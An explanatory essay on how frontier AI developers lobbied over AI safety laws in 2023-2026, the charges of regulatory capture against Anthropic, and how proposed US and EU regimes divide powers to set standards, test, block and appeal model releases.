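The leading developers have asked for regulation in general more readily than they have supported particular bills. They also disagree with one another, and several have changed position since 2023.

### The companies' record

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, both proposed licences in May 2023. Microsoft published a paper calling for licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists Microsoft's proposal among several modelled on drug approval.

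In 2024, the leading developers had to take a position on a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over a catastrophe.

Meta and Google opposed the bill in letters that June. Meta argued that it would endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open models. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August to oppose it and call for federal rules instead. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July and got many of them. On 21 August its chief executive,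 Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk said a few days later that California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Developers remained divided in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the open-model developer Mistral, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against state AI rules and the candidates who back them. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation isn't a statement of OpenAI's policy. Meta set up similar groups. Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB 53 on 8 September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who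 favour AI safeguards.

By September 2026, more of the leaders wanted national action. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside every leading company and for regulation to slow development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, and Musk backed the essay. Anthropic then shared a draft bill with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden much state law.

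### The cartel charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had been attacking Anthropic for a year by then. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026, he said that Anthropic didn't want competition from open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In August, he ridiculed a proposed body for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. When Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, according to Erick Erickson's column for Townhall.

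A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output or keep prices up. Cartels tend to break down because each member gains by cheating. The leading AI companies spend heavily partly because each fears that a rival will overtake it, so if they all slowed down, each could spend less and keep its place. Evaluators inside every company would notice if that company secretly sped up, and a law would bind any company that refused to join. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares the plan to American railways' lobbying for published rates, which stopped members of their cartels from secretly undercutting one another.

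Erickson adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily, while legal liability grows with what a product does. He finds it revealing that Amodei calls for audits in his essay but doesn't mention product liability. But in July 2024 Anthropic had asked California to rely less on enforcement before harm occurs and more on holding developers responsible for catastrophes that do occur, so the omission is weak evidence that the company wants to avoid liability altogether.

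The cartel argument is serious because it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on whom it covers. If it bound only the companies at the frontier, others would have more time to close the gap, but they would come under the limit once they caught up, so they could match the leaders but not pass them. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, so smaller competitors would have been free to grow until they reached that size. The leaders would be much better protected if the slowdown also covered Chinese developers and open models. Amodei wants coordination with China, which the American Conservative sees as closing off another source of competition.

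### Who pays the evaluators?

Sacks also denied that METR, the nonprofit testing organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is independent of Anthropic. In the most elaborate version of this accusation, a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the post without verifying it and added replies from people Bass accused. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) relied partly on METR's disclosures.

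| Alleged tie | What the people and organisations involved have disclosed |
|---|---|
| METR's staff are close to Anthropic's | METR discloses that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models |
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirms this and says he gets no personal benefit |
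| Those shares are most of the foundation's portfolio | Unconfirmed: the latest tax filing of his Good Ventures Foundation lists $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic |
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round | Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant |
| A co-founder of METR's alleged funder, Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president | Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder, has disclosed the marriage in his own writing |

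Bass valued the foundation's shares at more than $7.7 billion. That is 0.8% of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, but Protos reports that Forbes gave 0.8% as the most the foundation might hold. How much the shares matter to METR also depends on how much of its budget comes from Moskovitz. The American Conservative says only that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds METR "in part". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied to Bass that the shares hadn't gone to his organisation.

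METR's own account therefore contradicts Bass's claim that it is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR isn't as detached as an accountant auditing a stranger. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, the payment is a more direct conflict of interest than anything the critics have shown about METR.

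These ties give METR a possible reason to be lenient with Anthropic, but they don't show that it would be harsh with a startup. Karpf (2026), who wants stricter regulation, attacks the same plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He expects it to stop very little, whereas Sacks expects it to delay new models. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but expects evaluators without government power behind them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He argues that if evaluators earn far less than the Anthropic staff working beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

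Amodei answered a different critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, by listing decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. They included supporting SB 53, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. According to thezvi, the decisions did cost Anthropic a substantial amount, though in several cases it had little choice. Calvin's own list included Anthropic dropping its promise to pause if it couldn't show that a model was safe enough. Costly choices are some evidence that Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, which disadvantage its Chinese rivals, so a sincere company and a calculating one might both support them.

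The accusers have interests too. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups, and Meta would have to comply with the rules it campaigns against. A page on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for an industry's tactic of complaining about capture to avoid regulation. These interests don't refute the complaint, just as Anthropic's financial interest doesn't refute its warnings.

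### What studies of lobbying have found

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asking what regulatory capture might look like and how companies were pursuing influence. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They most often named agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it persuades officials to focus on some problems rather than others, or to treat its own safety policy as the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in ten.

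Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said that AI companies hadn't yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them. The other thought regulatory barriers were minor compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. The first reason is weaker now that the leaders earn tens of billions of dollars a year, but the second still holds for duties that cost as little as those in the state laws.

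Most interviewees also didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. But Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Small challengers can seek special treatment too. Two of the experts cited Mistral as an example of the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

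Yew and Judge examine how companies use the language of safety to keep rules voluntary. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that methods for testing AI risks were still "nascent" and that officials should help develop them. During the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic argued that their immaturity was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early. Yet both companies' safety policies rely on such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge see a feedback loop in which companies treat the tests as rigorous enough for self-governance but too immature for binding law.

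The two positions can be consistent. A rough test may be good enough to make a careful company pause and still be too unreliable to justify a fine. But if the tests are that unreliable, the public has less reason to trust voluntary promises based on them. Yew and Judge claim only that the companies' safety work can also head off regulation, not that it is ineffective. Anthropic's argument didn't lead to outright opposition, and Amodei later gave SB 1047 his cautious approval.

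*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence, though it can't show which comments persuaded anyone. Companies can also use lobbyists, private meetings and congressional hearings, where they don't have to cite sources.

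The broadest evidence on which companies want regulation comes from outside AI. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, trained an algorithm to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser rules. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, reports that about two-thirds of the reports with a clear position favoured regulation. Larger firms were more likely to support it, with a gap of 12 percentage points between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sales, as the researchers explain in ProMarket. The gap was greatest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed, as their theory predicts. It remained after they accounted for firms' lobbying budgets, research spending and environmental and social ratings.

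Frontier AI's concentration and mostly fixed compliance costs suggest that its leaders should favour strict rules, but Macedoni and Weinberger also found that firms with heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tend to oppose regulation. A company with tens of billions of dollars in AI data centres may be in that position. Size didn't predict the companies' views on SB 1047 either. Google and Meta, by far the largest of the leading developers, opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which was much smaller, came close to endorsing it. Five or six companies can't disprove a pattern found across thousands of reports, but they do show that the pattern is a poor guide to what any one AI developer will want.

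### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of political alliance, using the example of laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly give the politicians money.

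The American Conservative applies the idea to AI safety campaigners and the companies that would profit from regulation. It also fits opponents of regulation, among whom people who believe in open software campaign alongside investors who don't want their companies regulated. A single company can also combine both motives, since Amodei may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also run a business that would benefit from his solution.

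The bootleggers' profits aren't evidence for or against closing shops on Sundays, but they are a reason to examine the law's details, because the two groups want different things once it exists. Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, a safety campaigner should want evaluators who can stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, while a company that only wants protection from competition would want evaluators who make trouble for its rivals and leave it alone.

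### What a company's position can show

A company that supports a rule presumably expects to do better under it than under the likely alternative, which may be other regulation rather than none. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion with no new law, $9 billion under a single federal law and $8 billion under differing state laws. If it thinks the states will pass their own laws unless Congress acts, it will lobby for the federal law, even though it would earn $1 billion more with no new law at all. This may be part of why companies that fought state bills now ask Congress for national rules.

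A rule that benefits an established developer may not harm newcomers. Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing. A law that made Meta and xAI do as much would help Anthropic compete with those two frontier developers, but it might not affect a startup below the law's threshold. A developer may also support a rule because it would make customers trust AI more, which would help newcomers too.

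Leading developers' opposition to a rule is no more conclusive than their support. In the earlier five-firm example, the incumbents had good reason to oppose a new compliance cost, even though it made them harder to replace. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't show that the bill would have opened up the market.

A company's position is still weak evidence of a rule's effect, and the text of the bill is usually better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading developers support 60% of the rules that would entrench them and 40% of those that wouldn't. Someone who thought a new rule had a 50% chance of entrenching the leaders should raise that estimate to 60% on learning that the leaders support it.

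The amendments companies ask for are better evidence than their general position on regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to match them. A developer that asks for its own testing method to become compulsory is seeking an advantage over newcomers, whatever its reasons. One that asks for exemptions for startups, as Altman did in 2023, is giving up some of that advantage.

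Groups other than AI developers might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have exploited existing rules. It points out that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also press a central AI regulator to protect them from the technology. An agency that gave in to them would hold back both OpenAI and its challengers.

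Capture by the leading developers could also produce a rule that is too weak, as most of the experts in Wei's interviews feared. According to thezvi, Calvin criticised Anthropic's draft bill on these grounds, objecting that it would displace significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's AI. A weaker rule isn't necessarily cheaper for newcomers. If Congress kept a yearly audit but gave nobody the power to act on the results, a challenger would still have to pay for the audit, and the public would gain little safety.

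## Who gets to decide under each design?

Anyone who drafts an AI safety law has to assign at least six powers, which needn't all go to the same body. They must choose who sets the standard (for example, how much help a model may give a person who wants to make a virus), who decides which developers it covers, who tests their models, who can block a release, who hears a developer's appeal, and who can change the rule when it turns out to be wrong. Under a yearly audit that nobody may act on, the developer still decides whether to release its model.

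The power to write a safety test can matter more than the power to block models based on their scores. Suppose an agency may block any model that scores above 50 on a biology exam, and a committee of companies writes the exam. The committee can choose questions hard enough to keep its members' models below 50, so the agency can't block them.

By the autumn of 2026, the European Union already had a law in force, and the United States had several proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency that can stop a release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded watchdog. OpenAI has proposed that the government test models but have no veto. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would divide the work between the Commerce Department and private verifiers, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review models itself.

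| Design | Sets the standard | Says who is covered | Tests | Can block a release | Hears appeals | Changes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | Government | Government, with a yearly review | Government or authorised private evaluators | Government | Courts, under general law | Government |
| Gottheimer's review | Government | Government | Government | Release waits for the review or its deadline | Courts, under general law | Government |
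| Hassabis's watchdog | The watchdog | The watchdog, through benchmarks | The watchdog, with government help | Nobody at first, perhaps the watchdog later | A federal agency, then courts, if it copies finance | The watchdog, under federal supervision |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and Commerce; developers write the details | Congress; Commerce can only narrow it | Developers, auditors and private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Commerce, then federal courts | Commerce within limits, otherwise Congress |
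| OpenAI's blueprint | Federal testing centre, with developers' help | Left to Congress | Testing centre and private assessors | Nobody | No block to appeal against | Testing centre and Congress |
| EU AI Act | EU law, with a code of practice and later private standards | EU law and the Commission | Developers; the AI Office can test too | European Commission | EU courts | EU legislature; Commission for thresholds |

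### An agency that can stop a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block an unsafe model or reverse its release. Amodei left open whether the testers would be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

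Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of a longer framework, describes a power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. It proposes fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. A heavy fine may deter a release without blocking it, so the developer still makes the final decision, and a very rich one might decide to pay.

In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet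 With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, except for safety work.

The agency's power to extend the wait could let it decide which company leads the industry. Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. An official who added 90 days to one company's wait and nothing to its rival's could put the rival ahead.

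Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video startup, objected that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator, and that Amodei had written nothing about constraining its officials. The concern is fair to raise about the waiting period, but Amodei had addressed the danger in June, when he wanted to confine the blocking power to the four risks and protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits are hard to turn into procedure. Published criteria and written reasons would help, but the government provided little of either when it halted Anthropic's own models that month.

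After reviewing 50 models, an agency like this would have expertise and dangerous test results that nobody else was allowed to see, so Congress could find it hard to give the job to anyone new. Expertise can also stay with the regulated company, as it does under the FAA, Amodei's template. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. In 2020, congressional investigators named excessive delegation as one cause of the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Congress tightened the rules on delegation, but the FAA kept its authority.

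Control over appointments is another route to influence, and politicians may have more of it than companies do. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Commerce Department's testing centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Refusing to hire anyone from a leading developer avoids one conflict of interest, but it also rules out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

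Anthropic's framework includes some checks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants the government to review the coverage criteria at least once a year and eventually to replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do. A capability threshold would cover a small but dangerous model, but it would also give officials more discretion, because a developer can count its own computing operations but has to accept somebody else's judgement of what its model can do.

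Gottheimer would also keep the review inside the government. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, he thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. His November bill would let a developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the agency couldn't block a developer simply by being slow.

### A watchdog that the industry pays for

Hassabis based his model on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbroking firms fund and, with few exceptions, must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that regulates its members under the supervision of a government agency.

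FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC reviews changes to FINRA's rules and can reject them or impose changes of its own. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA therefore makes most decisions first, but the government can overrule it. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold such a power without government review. An AI watchdog might therefore need a federal official to confirm its most drastic decisions before they took effect.

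Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes how Hassabis would adapt this for AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, any model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most of the board would be independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The other members would represent industry, government and open-source developers. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

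The plan attracted unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, according to Kahn, while Altman and Musk praised it more cautiously. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence, thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal for the White House, under which the SEC would be the supervisor.

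FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting reported that it labelled none in the first year and counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. None of this suggests that FINRA's main fault is treating newcomers too harshly.

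An AI version of FINRA would depend far more on each member than FINRA does, with its more than 3,000 member firms. If five AI developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would supply a fifth of it, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. Compulsory fees would remove that threat. They would also spare the watchdog from having to seek money from Congress each year, which would help it hire good people but make it harder for Congress to control.

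The watchdog would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", so it would control who was covered. Its industry members would have an obvious reason to include a cheap open-weight rival. They might instead want to exclude it, because customers may prefer a model with the frontier label, which Hassabis expects to carry prestige. An independent majority on the board offers some protection against both kinds of bias, provided that the companies don't choose the independent members.

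The power to coordinate a slowdown would be even more valuable. Competitors who privately agreed to slow down would risk an antitrust suit, whereas an authorised body under federal supervision might organise the same thing lawfully. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the system's standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Without such a plan, the industry could set the standards for years while nobody had the power to block.

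### Commerce, verifiers and courts

The FRONTIER Act splits the powers more finely. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, after publishing drafts and taking comments, and would review the requirements every year. Verifiers licensed by the Under Secretary would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

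A verifier couldn't block a release. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could follow the initial 45-day halt with a final order lasting 90 days, and would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal courts in Washington. Every order would also go to Congress.

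These protections are much better than what Anthropic had in June, when it had to negotiate with no established procedure, but they work slowly. amuseonx notes that the bill limits court review of the provisional orders, except for constitutional claims. A developer could lose 45 days before a judge considered whether its model was dangerous.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to prevent improvised halts. Officials could still try to restrict a model for a different reason, such as keeping controlled technology away from foreign citizens, which is how the export controls on Anthropic's models worked.

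Unusually, the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects newcomers, because an official couldn't extend the rules to a troublesome startup. It also weakens safety, because if better training methods made a dangerous model possible with half the computation, only Congress could bring it under the law. Large developers would also have a reason to lobby for higher thresholds, since the Under Secretary must review them at least every two years.

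The Commerce Secretary would be best placed to take control of the divided powers. The Secretary, who can halt a model, would also appoint and supervise the Under Secretary, who writes the requirements and licenses the verifiers. The main checks would be the courts and yearly reports on the verifiers by Congress's auditors. Whether the verifiers could become a closed group is a separate problem.

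Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification, praised the bill because it doesn't write one testing method into law, but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. The bill as drafted lets the Secretary use the office's strongest power only once a catastrophe looks imminent, and by then a model may already have been stolen or published.

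### Tests without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

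The deadline makes CAISI's budget as important as its legal powers. Suppose CAISI has a 60-day deadline and two teams that each need 30 days to test a model, so it can finish four models in time. If five developers submit models in the same week, one can release its model untested. Khan suggests a limited extension for CAISI instead of automatic approval.

Khan's more important objection is to the influence leading developers would have over the tests. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, so OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with those developers. Some help is unavoidable because most of the experts work for them. But the developers would also supply many of the measurements, and defining a benchmark means deciding what counts as dangerous. Khan considers this a more durable form of influence than the statute itself. She would let companies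 contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get outsiders to validate them and keep the final say over the text.

She also questions why OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors. Certification makes sense when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government testers could examine them directly, and wouldn't be paid by the labs they assessed.

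CAISI itself was far from entrenched. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress had never formally authorised it. A House draft that June would have done so, with $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget, for three years. Some permanence is useful here, because an administration can easily rename, ignore or close a centre that exists only by an earlier administration's decision, and developers have little reason to obey testers who may be gone next year.

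OpenAI has supported more than one design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Altman also proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. A developer in India or France might need approval from a body led by the home government of its biggest competitors. By September, OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by amuseonx.

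### Europe's mixture

In the European Union, the European Commission holds the strongest powers over frontier models, but others write much of the detail. The AI Act sets out general duties, and the Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to turn them into a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including the developers, contributed to the code, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it is obeying the law. Meta refused to sign, so it has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

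The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission can also raise or lower the computing threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as covered. This gives the Commission more control over coverage than the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary.

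The code is a stopgap until official European standards for these models exist. The EU normally asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write such standards. Companies send many of the experts on the associations' committees. A startup of 12 people can't spare several engineers for two years of meetings, as Google can. A company that follows an official standard is generally presumed to comply with the law, so a committee's wording can matter more than a clause in the Act.

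The people who write the first rules are likely to keep their influence for a long time. Developers have built their compliance systems around the code of practice, and the standards committees will probably start from it because that disturbs the fewest companies. The Commission has some control over the committees, because it can refuse to recognise a poor standard and, if necessary, write common requirements itself. Outsiders can at least read the results, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to official standards that form part of EU law.

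### A floor or a ceiling

American lawmakers also have to decide which powers to leave to the states. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

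The best argument for a national rule is about democracy as much as cost. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, lockestep1776 observes that a company trains a frontier model once and serves it everywhere. A developer subject to both New York's and California's rules will work to New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York's legislators therefore set the deadline for companies in California, where voters can't remove them.

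A single federal rule would cut challengers' compliance costs, but the largest developers would then have only one legislature and one agency to persuade. The federal regulator would also gain, because if California and New York can't try anything different, nobody can point to a state whose rules work better.

In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading preemption proposal. They have an interest in keeping their own authority, but they also had reason to be suspicious. According to thezvi's *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the White House's March 2026 outline would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and replaced them with almost nothing. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* had proposed a better exchange in October 2025, with federal disclosure duties for leading developers in return for a three-year halt to certain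 kinds of state AI law.

Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor. If Congress required one audit a year, California could still demand two, which a federal ceiling would prevent. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei cites the urgency of the situation and says that states should be free to go further in most areas. This fits his broader complaint that Congress moves far more slowly than AI. A ceiling that was high enough in 2027 might be much too low by 2029, and the states would have to wait for Congress to raise it.

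That fits poorly with the draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress a few weeks earlier, which would have overridden much state law. It is closer to Anthropic's June position that Congress should override the states only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Amodei also opposed letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits, which partly answers the critics who had noticed that his September essay called for audits but left out liability.

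A floor would hurt competition, because the strictest state would again set the rule for everyone and a challenger would have to keep up with several legislatures. But a badly timed ceiling could be worse. Khan warns that Congress can abolish state laws in a day, while a federal testing system will take years to build. California's law already works. If preemption came first, there might be several years with no working rule at either level. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal tests were ready. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would instead have let one preemption provision lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

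### One authority or several

Giving all six powers to one agency has advantages. An agency that can both test and block models can act within hours, before a stolen or published model has been copied too widely to recall. If the agency fails, voters and legislators know whom to blame, whereas if the powers were divided, a developer, a verifier and a Commerce official could each blame the other two. Fewer people would also need to see the classified tests.

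Dividing authority can reduce mistakes, but the result depends on how the law combines the decisions. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly pass 10% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs approval from both, 1% of dangerous models get through and 19% of safe ones are rejected. If approval from either is enough, 19% of dangerous models get through and 1% of safe ones are rejected.

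| Who must approve | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two reviewers | 19% | 1% |

Requiring both approvals suits irreversible dangers, although newcomers would find the extra rejections harder to survive. All of this depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both use the same benchmark and it doesn't cover one way of making a virus, the second reviewer adds cost but no safety. Khan's warning about who writes the benchmarks therefore applies to a divided system too.

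Dividing authority also protects against favouritism. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue on constitutional grounds for spreading authority over AI among several institutions that can check one another. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show that such a system would catch more dangerous models. In the case of Anthropic's Fable, a single department decided that the model was too dangerous, set the terms for its return and judged whether Anthropic had met them. Allowing an independent appeal would hardly have slowed the department if the halt had stayed in force during the appeal.

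The powers don't all need to be divided in the same way. An emergency halt has to be quick, which favours giving that power to one official, with a short time limit. Writing the standard, deciding what it covers and hearing appeals are slower work, and the official who can order the halt doesn't need to control any of them.

### What the next Congress inherits

For now, developers keep most of the six powers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei also credits it with encouraging steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody outside a company can use it to block a model. It could still become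 the basis for a later law.

On 4 October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. If the bill hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts them at 250 or more of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats.

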